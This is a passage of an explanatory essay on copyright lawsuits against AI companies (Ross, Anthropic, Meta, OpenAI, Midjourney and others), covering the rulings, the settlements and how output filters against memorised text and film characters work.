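Ross argued that it had copied the headnotes only as an intermediate step, to turn them into numerical data about how legal words relate to each other. Courts had excused programmers who copied software to make compatible products. Bibas replied that those programmers had needed to copy, whereas Ross could have written its own questions or hired LegalEase to write them without using Westlaw. He also considered Ross's purpose the same as Westlaw's, since both products helped lawyers find relevant cases.

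On market harm, Bibas found that Ross had set out to replace Westlaw. He also thought the copying could harm a potential market for data to train legal AI. The first point seems sufficient without the second, which is weaker because Thomson Reuters had refused to sell to Ross. If losing a possible licence fee counts as market harm, almost any unlicensed training causes it. The two California judges who ruled on training with books in June 2025 rejected similar arguments.

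### The appeal

At both sides' request, Bibas sent the Third Circuit two questions before trial: whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross's use of them was fair. Three other judges heard the appeal on 11 June 2026. Ross's lawyer conceded that the two products were the same to a user "at some level", according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. On 29 September the court ruled for Thomson Reuters on both questions.

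The judges accepted that training an AI program was arguably a slightly different use of the headnotes but called it "minimally transformative" at best, as TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) reports. Ross pointed to Google Books, which had scanned whole libraries and won its fair use case. Brinsa explains that the judges considered that case different because Google's search tool served a different purpose from reading and could lead people to buy the books, while Ross wanted lawyers to stop using Westlaw.

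The judges were harsher than Bibas on one factor, the amount copied. Ross stressed that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the judges answered that each headnote is a complete work and that Ross had no need to take any because the opinions were free. Ross used the headnotes because that was easier, and the judges held that ease, unlike necessity, does not justify copying.

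Some critics question whether the headnotes deserved protection at all. Under the merger rule, copyright does not protect an expression when there are hardly any other ways to express the idea. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied this rule. The objection has some force because there are only so many ways to state a narrow point of law accurately in a sentence or two, although Bibas had thought there were many.

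### Why the judges set generative AI apart

Both courts stated that Ross's tool was not generative AI. Montgomery-Reeves explains that it could not create new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. Bibas had added a similar reservation in 2025 because the technology was changing quickly.

It's less clear why this difference should matter. The most likely reason is that a model that writes can serve many purposes unrelated to the works in its training data. A general chatbot trained on Westlaw's headnotes could also write poems and debug code, so its developer could more plausibly claim a new purpose. Ross's software only did legal search, which Westlaw also did.

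But the reasoning in the appeal depends mostly on competition and on the free alternative that Ross ignored, not on whether software writes its own sentences. A company that trained a generative model on the headnotes to sell legal research would probably lose for the same reasons. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, had already called that distinction murky after the trial court's ruling. In *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, took the appeal as bad news for generative AI companies. Brinsa thinks the decision should not be read as a ruling on ChatGPT, but expects other courts to borrow its method of asking what the training was for.

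The decision may not be final. Ross has asked the full Third Circuit to rehear the case (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*) and reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review it (PayAuthors, *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review*, 2026).

The appeals ruling came about six years and four months after the complaint, and nearly five years and eight months after Ross closed. Neither court had ordered Ross to stop selling its product, but the lawsuit took it off the market long before there was a legal rule for Ross to follow.

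### Would Ross have failed anyway?

There is a reasonable case that Ross would have closed even without the lawsuit. It had raised £6.6 million in 2017, three years before the lawsuit, according to Legal Futures' *AI pioneer closes in face of Thomson Reuters claim*. A start-up in that position needs new investors soon, and many fail to find them. The complaint also came in the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, which made raising money harder. The founders had a strong incentive to blame Thomson Reuters for the closure, especially as they were about to file a counterclaim that did so.

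Investors and buyers clearly still wanted AI legal research after Ross closed. In the closure announcement, Ross's founders recommended three other research services to their customers: Fastcase, vLex and Casetext. All three stayed in business, and Casetext did well enough that Thomson Reuters bought it in 2023 for $650 million. Ross may have been a weaker company than Casetext, but some firms had already left Westlaw for Ross, which suggests there was demand for its product too.

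The lawsuit probably explains why Ross closed when it did, but it is much harder to say whether Ross would still exist without it. If Ross had raised money in 2020, it would soon have faced chatbots that could both find the cases for a memo and draft it. Ross's revenue and its correspondence with investors would help answer this, particularly if an investor had agreed to terms and then pulled out after the complaint.

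### What lawyers used instead

Ross's product has not returned. Andrew Arruda, one of the company's founders, hoped to win the case and then rebuild, according to Legal Futures, but the company has lost both rulings on fair use.

Ross's customers lost access to AI legal search only briefly, if at all. They had 51 days' notice and three recommended replacements. Lawyers could also get AI search from Thomson Reuters, which used its headnotes to train Westlaw's WestSearch Plus feature. Refusing Ross a licence therefore kept useful training data from a competitor, but lawyers still had AI search. In the Third Circuit, other companies in the same business supported Ross in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025).

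The appeal does not stop a new competitor from building what Ross built. Court opinions are still free to use, so a company could pay lawyers to write 25,000 questions directly from them. A language model could now draft most of those questions.

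## Chatbots that reproduce books, lyrics and news

Ross closed partly because it could not raise money during a lawsuit. The companies behind the best-known chatbots have been able to raise money while being sued, and rights holders have so far won mainly payments from them rather than changes to their products. The largest payment is Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with book authors and publishers in *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Smaller disputes over chatbot output have changed products faster, usually by leading companies to block one kind of answer.

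### The pirated library in *Bartz v. Anthropic*

The thriller writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 for copying their books to train Claude. They did not claim that Claude had ever reproduced passages from the books.

Anthropic first downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites, mostly Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. By 2024 its staff had grown nervous about the legal risk, and the company began buying millions of printed books, cutting off the bindings and scanning the pages.

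Judge Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use. Scanning purchased books was fair use too, since it only replaced a paper copy with a digital one. But downloading pirated copies to keep in a permanent library was not, and he ordered a trial over the pirated copies.

At that point Anthropic had little to fear from three authors. Ten books at the maximum of $150,000 each come to $1.5 million. The danger came on 17 July, when Alsup let them represent the owners of every eligible book in the two pirate collections. To be eligible, a book needed an ISBN or Amazon's equivalent, and a copyright registration early enough to allow statutory damages. The final list had 482,460 works, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The range of ordinary and wilful damages was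 therefore

$$482{,}460 \times \$750 \approx \$362 \text{ million} \quad \text{to} \quad 482{,}460 \times \$150{,}000 \approx \$72 \text{ billion}$$

The settlement comes to about $3,100 per book before lawyers' fees and costs, four times the ordinary minimum and 2% of the maximum.

The $72 billion figure exaggerates the danger, because a jury would have had to find wilful infringement and award the maximum for every book. Alsup noted that $750 is the most common award in copyright cases, and some judges doubt that the Constitution allows enormous statutory awards to large classes. Still, even $10,000 per book would have cost Anthropic $4.8 billion, and the trial was less than five months away. The company agreed to settle in August, within six weeks of the class ruling and while its request to appeal it was pending. Alsup had already accepted the company's main argument about training, so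 the size of the class best explains the payment.

Anthropic could afford the settlement. In early September 2025, a week after the settlement became public, the company announced $13 billion of new investment. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* puts Anthropic's 2026 valuation at $965 billion, so the settlement was about 0.16% of that.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. Owners had claimed about 91% of the books. Anthropic is paying in four instalments that end in September 2027, according to Silicon Canals. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several people have appealed against the approval.

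Under the settlement, Anthropic must destroy the pirated copies but keeps its models. One objector wanted the models deleted, and Martínez-Olguín replied that this went beyond the scope of the settlement. Anthropic told the court that it had never used any part of the two pirate collections to train a commercially released model. *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (Associated Press, 2026), however, describes the payment as compensation for training Claude on pirated copies. If Anthropic's statement is true, destroying the files could not have made Claude worse.

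Anthropic did not withdraw any models because of the case, and Claude's users did not lose any capabilities or specific outputs. There is also no sign that Anthropic delayed a model. It released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, four days after Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval.

The authors gave up only their claims over past copying. They can still sue over Claude's outputs, or over anything Anthropic has done since 25 August 2025. Under the fair use ruling, developers can avoid another case like *Bartz* fairly cheaply by buying a copy of each book. But other courts do not have to follow Alsup's ruling, so relying on it is still risky.

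### Market dilution in *Kadrey v. Meta*

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Chhabria ruled in a similar case. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta over its Llama models. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries.

The case depended mostly on the fourth fair use factor, harm to the market for the originals. The authors argued that Llama could reproduce their books, but experts could not get it to produce more than 50 words from any of them, even with prompts designed to extract text. The authors also argued that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training, but Chhabria rejected this argument as circular.

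Chhabria was much more interested in market dilution, an argument the authors had barely made. A romance novelist loses few sales if a chatbot prints a paragraph of her book, but she may lose many if readers can generate endless romances for almost nothing, even if none copies a sentence of hers. Chhabria thought this kind of harm would often defeat a fair use defence, but the authors had offered no real evidence of it, so Meta won.

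The main objection is that copyright protects an author's expression but does not protect her from competition. New romance novelists take readers from existing ones without infringing their copyrights. OpenAI (2026) argues, in its brief against a group of authors suing it, that harm from new works that copy nothing does not count. Chhabria's answer to this objection was that a model competes at a much larger scale than a person, the same point he made against Alsup's comparison with schoolchildren. The US Copyright Office had endorsed a similar theory in May 2025.

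The statute's wording supports Chhabria's argument, since the fourth factor concerns the effect of the "use", and the copying makes it possible for a model to flood the market. But the argument would be difficult to apply to one author at a time, because a single novel contributes almost nothing to a model's ability to write novels, and the model would probably flood the market without it.

A filter cannot fix market dilution, because the harm comes from the model's general ability to write novels or news reports. A developer that lost on this theory would have to license books on a large scale or stop its model from writing in whole genres. Of the legal theories in the book cases, this one is the most likely to take a capability away from users. So far it has not done so. Meta kept its models available, and because Llama is open-weight, Meta could not have recalled the copies that people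 had already downloaded.

### Why chatbots recite, and how developers stop them

The other disputes in this section concern outputs. Chatbots can recite text because, during training, a model repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage and adjusts its parameters to reduce its errors. If the same passage appears hundreds of times, as famous lyrics and often-quoted paragraphs do, the model can learn the exact sequence. This process does not distinguish text that is free to copy, such as the Gettysburg Address, from copyrighted text, such as a recent hit song.

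OpenAI describes four safeguards. It removes duplicate passages from the training data, including near-duplicates since GPT-3 in 2020. It adjusts the training procedure to discourage memorisation. After the main training, it teaches the model to recognise and refuse requests for copyrighted text. Finally, an output filter checks the words as the model generates them.

The output filter is a Bloom filter, a compact data structure for testing whether something belongs to a set. It stores a kind of fingerprint of each text sequence and can check a new one very quickly. It never misses a sequence that was added to it, but it sometimes flags one that was not. OpenAI could not check every answer against trillions of words of training data, so it ran tests to find the sequences its models were most likely to recite and added those to the filter. The filter does not catch memorised passages that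 the tests missed.

A developer can add the last two safeguards after training a model. They hide memorised text from the user but leave it in the model, which became a problem for OpenAI in Germany.

### Browse with Bing

In one early case, ChatGPT users temporarily lost the ability to browse the web. The first version of ChatGPT had no information about events after its training data ended, so in early 2023 OpenAI gave it the ability to search the web and read pages. By the end of June, paying users could switch this on as Browse with Bing. Some found that ChatGPT would print the full text of an article if they gave it the address, even if the article was behind a paywall.

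OpenAI switched off Browse on 3 July 2023. It said the feature could display content in ways the company did not want, such as by showing a page's full text, and that it wanted to do right by content owners. OpenAI restored Browse on 27 September.

No one had sued over Browse at that point, and no publisher had announced a legal threat. But authors had begun to sue OpenAI over training, and the company was negotiating with news publishers. It may also have wanted time to improve an unreliable test feature, but its explanation matches what it later changed. In *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief in the news publishers' case, OpenAI says that the model now limits how many words from a single source can appear in an answer. Most likely, OpenAI acted early to avoid a fight with publishers, and the delay was the time it took to build a fix.

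The lasting loss was free copies of paid articles. During the 86-day gap, people who wanted a chatbot with access to current information could use Microsoft's Bing Chat or Google's Bard, so the gap delayed one product more than it delayed what people could do.

### Lyrics in Claude and ChatGPT

Models memorise song lyrics more readily than most books because lyrics are short, popular and repeated on many websites. In October 2023 Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued Anthropic over the lyrics of 500 songs. They showed that Claude would print lyrics on request, and sometimes when they hadn't asked for them. When they asked it for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, it produced much of Don McLean's "American Pie".

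The publishers asked for a preliminary injunction that would make Anthropic keep effective filters against lyrics and stop it using their lyrics to train new models. The two sides agreed on the filters, and Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement on 2 January 2025, more than 14 months after the complaint. Anthropic promised to keep its existing filters on current models and apply them to new ones. If the publishers find lyrics getting through, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate. In March 2025 Lee refused to block the training, because the publishers had not shown that it would cause them irreparable harm.

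Anthropic already had filters in place, so it gave up almost nothing by promising to keep them. The agreement probably changed Claude very little when Lee signed it. It mattered more as a commitment, because Anthropic could no longer weaken the filters whenever they annoyed users.

Claude users can no longer expect to get the full lyrics of a particular song, but they can still ask what the song means or have Claude write a new one. Licensed websites also provide lyrics for free, so this loss seems as small as any in this section.

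The publishers sued Anthropic again in January 2026, this time over pirated downloads of works, including songbooks. They listed more than 20,000 songs and asked for over $3 billion, roughly the maximum for wilful infringement of 20,000 works. They evidently learned from *Bartz* that a claim about how a company obtained its data could be worth more than one about what its chatbot outputs.

In Germany, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT would reproduce in response to simple prompts. The Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA on 11 November 2025. It ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. The court also ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the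 amount of damages for later, according to the copyright blog TechnoLlama.

The judges based the storage order on memorisation. They reasoned that if a user can get the lyrics out of GPT-4 or GPT-4o with a simple request, the model must contain a copy, and that copy infringes copyright. The European exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because a lasting copy inside the model goes beyond analysis.

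The weak point in this reasoning is the word "copy". A model's parameters make certain words extremely likely to follow others, but they don't contain the lyrics anywhere that someone could find and delete them. However, a compressed music file doesn't contain anything that looks like a song either, and it is still considered a copy. The comparison seems fair when a short, ordinary prompt reproduces the whole text, but less fair the more of the text the user has to supply.

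If the order is upheld, an output filter would not be enough, because the lyrics would still be in the model. OpenAI could run the model on servers outside Germany, buy a licence from GEMA or train a new model without the songs. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI) on copyright* mentions licences, retraining, filters and internal rules on outputs as ways to comply.

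OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss advisory firm MME (2026), and the case went to the Munich Higher Regional Court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judges also pointed to a pending Hungarian case, in which the EU's highest court may settle how the copyright rules apply. OpenAI kept ChatGPT available in Germany. The ruling directly concerns nine songs. GEMA has brought a separate case against the music generator Suno.

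### Grammarly's Expert Review

In August 2025 the writing assistant Grammarly launched Expert Review, which commented on a user's draft in the manner of a named writer or scholar. In March 2026 journalists reported that the experts included Stephen King, several dead academics and some of the journalists' own colleagues, and that Grammarly had not asked for permission to use the names.

The company first responded by letting experts opt out by emailing to have their names removed. This made people angrier, partly because experts had to discover they were on the list before they could opt out. Within days the company disabled the feature and promised to redesign it so that experts could control whether and how it represented them. The same week, the investigative journalist Julia Angwin filed a class action in New York.

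The public criticism came before the lawsuit and was probably enough to end the feature. The company had already changed course once because of press reports, and it sells subscriptions to writers, the people who were complaining. The legal risk also made the feature harder to defend. Using a living person's name to sell a service is close to the centre of what the right of publicity covers, and a court would have to decide how much a disclaimer helps.

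OpenAI was able to remove Sky and keep its other voices, but Grammarly removed all of Expert Review because the feature offered little besides the names. Users still have the underlying capability, since Grammarly still comments on drafts and anyone can paste a chapter into a general chatbot and ask what Stephen King might say about it.

### The New York Times against OpenAI

The New York Times has made the most ambitious claim. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, after months of talks about a licence. The Verge (2023) reported that the newspaper wanted the court to stop the companies from training on its articles and make them remove those articles from their datasets. In its complaint, the newspaper also asked the court to order the destruction of all GPT models and training sets that contain its work.

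The court has since combined the lawsuit with others from authors and news publishers before Judge Sidney Stein. On 4 September 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers asked him for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. In *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), Axios expected him to decide within months whether the case should go to trial in 2027. Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the ruling was still pending on 2 November.

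#### How often ChatGPT copies the news

The publishers claim that ChatGPT reproduces their articles. OpenAI's expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim copying from the articles at issue, a rate of 0.00012%. The publishers' experts found rates at or below that. OpenAI's expert also tried to force the models to reproduce 19 articles, using more than 9,400 prompts, and they reproduced 2.3% of the text on average. The publishers' experts used over 250 million prompts and got partial copies of fewer than 2.6% of the articles.

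The first figure is less reassuring than it looks because almost any specific use of ChatGPT will be a tiny share of all conversations. Most people use it for things like recipes, homework and code. It would be more useful to know how often people who ask for an article get one. The forced tests come closer to measuring this, and they suggest that ChatGPT is a poor way to read news articles for free.

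The publishers also say that the sample is unreliable. In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accuse OpenAI of deleting or compressing billions of conversations and replacing millions that they had requested. They want Stein to bar OpenAI from using the sample and to treat it as established that ChatGPT systematically copied their articles. OpenAI in turn accuses the Times of deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models.

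Conversations from after OpenAI installed its output filter are better evidence of how well the filter works than of what the model has memorised. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million conversations from before the filter, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The authors' experts later searched 108 million conversations, the sum of the two sets, and found 31 cases of copying from the authors' books. If the 108 million include the conversations from before the filter, as the totals suggest, verbatim copying was very rare even without it.

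#### Training, dilution and the price of an archive

The publishers' stronger argument may be the one from *Kadrey*. They quote Chhabria's suggestion that news could be more vulnerable to indirect competition than other writing, and they offer some of the evidence that the plaintiffs in that case lacked. According to PPC Land, they calculate that generating a million 500-word news articles would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's prices. They also point to a company with four employees that runs 200 AI-written publications.

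This shows that imitation news is cheap to produce, but not that the Times has lost readers to it. OpenAI replies that the paper has more subscribers and revenue than ever, and an economist it hired found no effect of ChatGPT on visits to the sites of the publishers he could study in detail. Microsoft's records do show that people click through to the publishers' sites less often from its Copilot chatbot than from ordinary Bing search, but the public version of the publishers' brief redacts the size of the gap. In October 2026, the publishers withdrew a study from their evidence after OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had funded it without disclosing this.

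The US Justice Department has filed a brief on OpenAI's side. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, filed one supporting neither side.

The possible damages depend on whether the court counts each article or each daily issue as one work. The Times is suing over 6,030,928 articles published between 1928 and 2024. If each article is a separate work, the ordinary minimum is about $4.5 billion. If each daily issue is one work, as the rule on compilations might suggest, there are only about 35,000 works and the minimum falls to roughly $27 million. The publishers have asked Stein to rule that they can count by article. Both totals assume that the Times wins on every article and registered them all in time.

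#### Would anyone miss the models?

Destroying the models would be the most drastic result for users, but it's unlikely. No party asks Stein to order it in the September motions, since a court would consider it only after finding the companies liable. Axios describes a ruling for the Times as a threat to the industry's business models, which seems right mainly because of the money involved. In its *Third Amended Complaint* (2026), the Times says the companies owe it "billions of dollars".

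The case also covers fairly old models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o mini. In a related lawsuit by the publisher Ziff Davis, *Opinion & Order* (Stein, 2025) put the claims about newer models on hold. By February 2026, OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, the best known of the models still at issue, from ChatGPT. An order to destroy those models would therefore mainly hurt businesses that still depend on them. A court could later extend the same reasoning to current models, which would have a larger effect, but that would probably take years.

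OpenAI may be more exposed than Anthropic on piracy. OpenAI acknowledges that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on books from Library Genesis, whereas Anthropic denies training any released model on its pirated books. The Authors Guild and the other authors have asked Stein to rule that downloading those books was infringement. OpenAI argues that the downloading was one step in a lawful use. If Stein follows Alsup, that would probably lead to another large settlement.

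#### Reading the web

The claims about browsing are more likely to lead to a change that users would notice. When ChatGPT looks something up, it fetches web pages and uses them to write an answer. The publishers say this copies their articles again each time. OpenAI replies that it only extracts facts, which nobody owns, and that publishers could always have blocked it from their sites.

Publishers can block OpenAI's software by adding two lines to a file on their website, or by refusing its requests, as The Times did in April 2024. Reuters Institute research cited by PPC Land found that 48% of the most popular news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023. So ChatGPT users lost direct access to some news sites without any court order.

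The Wikimedia Foundation thinks that training ChatGPT was probably fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. If Stein agreed, OpenAI could keep its models but would need permission from more of the publishers whose pages ChatGPT fetches. OpenAI already has deals with more than 20 of them. The Times has a licensing deal with Amazon.

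## Image generators and film characters

Experts needed thousands of prompts to make ChatGPT reproduce fragments of news articles, but a single word could make an image generator produce a famous film character. Film studios have therefore focused on claims that the outputs infringe their rights, and the obvious remedy is an output filter. Between late 2024 and December 2025, Disney made similar demands of three AI companies. Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, complied in about two weeks. Google started removing material within days. Midjourney, an image generator, sent one brief reply and continued as before, even after Disney sued.

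### Midjourney before and after the lawsuit

Midjourney turns written requests into pictures for paying subscribers. According to Disney and Universal's *Complaint* (2025), it reportedly had nearly 21 million subscribers by September 2024, and it took in $300 million that year. Both studios sent cease-and-desist letters before suing. Midjourney told Disney on 11 December 2024 that it was reviewing the letter but did not write again, and it never answered Universal. In April 2025 it released V7, a better version of its image model, which still drew the studios' characters.

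The studios sued Midjourney in Los Angeles on 11 June 2025. Their 110-page complaint includes a claim about training, but most of it shows prompts next to the pictures that Midjourney returned. The prompt "Superhero fight scene" produced Spider-Man, and "Pixar" alone produced Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* The studios asked for damages and for an order barring Midjourney from offering its image service, or its upcoming video service, without copyright protections. Georgetown Law said such an order would force at least a temporary shutdown. That depends on how quickly Midjourney could install a filter, and reports soon showed that Midjourney already had one.

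Midjourney launched its video feature on 18 June, a week after the complaint. The feature animated pictures that users had already made, but at first it refused many pictures of the studios' characters. The block never applied to making still images. In July, the company also launched Midjourney TV, a round-the-clock stream of its users' videos. On 13 August, it announced an improvement in its "video moderation" that would mean "fewer blocked jobs". The studios say users could then animate the characters again.

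Warner Bros. Discovery, which owns Superman, Batman, Bugs Bunny and Scooby-Doo, sued Midjourney on 4 September. Its *Complaint* (2025) treats the short-lived block as proof that Midjourney knew it was infringing and could have stopped. New filters often block harmless requests, and Midjourney may have loosened this one mainly because subscribers complained, but that would not explain why it also let the characters back in. If the earlier lawsuit caused the block, it restricted one feature for eight weeks.

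Midjourney has since added V8, so it has launched a video generator, a video channel and a new image model while being sued.

### The defence, and where the case stands

Midjourney argues that training on publicly available images is fair use and that its users make the pictures its system outputs. In Disney, Universal and Midjourney's *Joint Rule 26(f) Report* (2025), which set out both sides' positions for the judge, Midjourney said that the vast majority of more than a billion user images had nothing to do with the studios' works, and that many of the rest were fan art or commentary. It also complained that the studios had never used its takedown procedure, which lets owners identify particular images for removal.

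The takedown argument is weak for an image generator, whatever its merits for a website that hosts uploads. Removing one picture of Yoda does not stop the generator from making another when the next subscriber types "yoda".

The argument about users is more dangerous for the studios. They mainly claim that Midjourney itself makes the copies, but in case the court disagrees, they also claim that it is liable for helping its users copy, which is called contributory infringement. In March 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed that kind of liability in a case about Cox, an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. Midjourney then asked for a ruling that the studios' contributory infringement claim fails as a matter of law (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment*, 2026). The studios replied that *Cox* still allows claims against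 companies that intentionally promote infringement (Law360, *Disney, Warner Fight AI Co.'s Bid To Trim Copyright Case*). Their best evidence that Midjourney did this is probably its Explore page, where anyone could search for "Darth Vader" and find rows of images of him, with the prompts that produced them.

Even if Midjourney wins this point, the studios could still argue that it is separately liable for profiting from copying that it had the power to stop. They would also still have their claim about training.

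The two sides have spent much of 2026 arguing over evidence. Midjourney says the studios' own staff and contractors use its service, and the studios cannot sue over technology they benefit from. Law360's *Midjourney Faces Discovery Limits Into Studios' AI Use* reports that in June a magistrate judge ordered the studios to hand over some information about their use of AI but rejected Midjourney's broader requests. According to Sizov's *Midjourney* (2026), the studios' lead lawyer, David Singer, has said they do not want to close Midjourney, only to stop it copying their films and shows.

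The magistrate judge's later order, dated 29 September, may matter more. It approved a protocol that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos it used to train V4 through V8 and its video model into cloud storage that the studios' lawyers control. A Midjourney representative must swear that the copy is complete. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) also reports that the motion about *Cox* was still pending.

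The data could increase the damages Midjourney would owe if it lost, by adding to the number of infringed works. The maximum statutory damages for wilful infringement of 500 works are $75 million, a quarter of Midjourney's 2024 revenue. The studios told the judge in 2025 that they expected to find many more infringed works in Midjourney's databases. A full list of the studios' films and episodes in the data could put Midjourney under the kind of pressure that led Anthropic to settle with authors, though on a smaller scale.

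By October 2026, no judge had ruled on whether Midjourney infringed any copyright. The judge sent the parties to private mediation in November 2025, soon after merging the two suits, but they were still fighting over evidence almost a year later. The studios originally proposed that all motions be filed by December 2026, and Midjourney proposed the end of March 2027. A group of visual artists sued Midjourney, Stability AI and others in January 2023, in the first copyright suit against generative AI companies, and their summary judgment hearing is now due on 17 February 2027, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026).

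### MiniMax

On 16 September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery also sued MiniMax, a Shanghai company whose Hailuo AI service generates videos. The claims resemble those against Midjourney, but these defendants also argue that a Californian court has no jurisdiction over them, according to AI Law Wiki's *Disney Enterprises v MiniMax*. Nanonoble, another defendant, has also invoked *Cox*.

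A foreign company can be hard to restrain even if it loses such a case. If MiniMax has few assets in the United States, the studios may struggle to collect damages, and a U.S. court order would not stop the company from serving customers elsewhere. An order could still lead American app stores and payment companies to drop Hailuo.

### The letters to Character.AI and Google

In the same week as the MiniMax suit, Disney sent Character.AI a cease and desist letter instead of suing. MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025) dates the letter to 18 September 2025. Character.AI's users create chatbots with names and personalities, and many had created Disney characters. Disney objected that these chatbots led children to think it had approved them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Disney also cited a report by two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative,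 which had found chatbots on the service engaging in grooming and sexual exploitation.

By the time the letter became public on 30 September, Character.AI had removed the characters. It told Reuters, in a report that 97.9 WEVE carried, that users had generated all the characters on its service but that rights holders should decide how people interact with their property. It accepted an opt-out rule without contesting it, within 12 days if MLex's date is right.

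Copyright explains Character.AI's removal of characters in September better than child safety does. The company was already under heavy criticism over teenagers' use of its chatbots, but the September change removed the characters Disney had complained about and did not restrict teenagers. The company announced a ban on under-18s in late October (Fortune, 2025), and that change did not remove any characters. The safety scandal probably explains why the company did not want to contest Disney's complaint, since a lawsuit would have put those chatbots in front of a jury.

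In a letter on 10 December 2025, Disney accused Google of copying its works on a massive scale to train image and video generators and then distributing the results, including on YouTube. Disney had raised the matter privately for months, and its chief executive, Bob Iger, said the talks had made no progress. Within days of the letter, Google took down dozens of AI-generated videos of Disney characters from YouTube. By early 2026, its Gemini chatbot was also refusing to draw Disney characters that it had previously drawn.

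Disney had complained to Google privately for months before sending its formal letter in December, apparently with little effect, so Google was slower to act than it seems when counting from December. Disney sent the letter one day before announcing that it was licensing its characters to OpenAI for video, which gave it a new reason to stop other companies from offering them without a license. In 2026, it also wrote to ByteDance about a video generator.

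### How a filter recognises a character

Warner Bros. Discovery names three ways to protect its characters. A company can leave them out of the training data, reject prompts that ask for them, or screen the pictures before anyone sees them. The first requires a new model. An output filter combines the other two, and typically works like this:

1. The user types a prompt. A program checks it against a list of protected names. A second program may look for descriptions that avoid the name, such as a man in black armour with a red laser sword. If the user uploads a picture to work from, the service can check that too.
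2. If the prompt passes, the image model generates a picture, which the service holds back for a moment.
3. A matching program converts the picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places similar-looking pictures close together. It compares this with the embeddings of stored reference pictures of protected characters.
4. If the closest match is too close, the service discards the picture and shows a refusal. Otherwise the user receives it.

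The third and fourth steps come down to a simple rule. The service blocks a picture with embedding *x* if

$$\max_i \frac{x \cdot r_i}{\lVert x \rVert \, \lVert r_i \rVert} > \tau$$

where the *r*ᵢ are the embeddings of the reference pictures and *τ* is a threshold that the company chooses. The fraction is near 1 when two pictures look alike.

Screening prompts takes little computing power because the service refuses a request before generating an image. But it can't catch a prompt like "Superhero fight scene", which names no character, so a company that wants to keep Spider-Man out also needs image matching. OpenAI's text filter can look for exact sequences of words, but a generator almost never draws Spider-Man the same way twice, so an image filter has to measure resemblance. If the similarity threshold is low, the filter will block any man in a cape and tights, and if it is high, the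 filter will miss a Batman drawn in an unusual style. The filter also can't tell a lawful parody from an infringing copy.

Midjourney already refused prompts for violence and nudity, with a message from its "AI Moderator". Its temporary block on video was similar, but it checked the picture the user wanted to animate.

The filter runs alongside the model and does not change its parameters, so the model can still draw the character. A company can install a filter in days without retraining anything and switch it off just as quickly, as Midjourney did. The filter also applies only to the company's own service. Someone who runs a downloaded open-weight model at home does not have to use it.

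### Getty Images and whether a model is a copy

A filter also ended part of the main British case, which Getty Images, a photo licensing company, brought against Stability AI in London in January 2023. Stability had trained its open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures from the internet, including Getty's. When the trial began in June 2025, Getty was making a claim about training, a claim about outputs and several others.

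Getty dropped its training claim against Stability AI during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and British copyright law does not cover copying done abroad. It dropped its output claim partly because Stability AI had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures, so Getty already had what it could have hoped to win on that claim. Getty is suing Stability AI separately in California.

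Getty's remaining claim was more unusual. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a work, and an article counts as one if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an infringing copy, even though the model did not store any of the photographs, because training it in Britain would have infringed Getty's copyrights.

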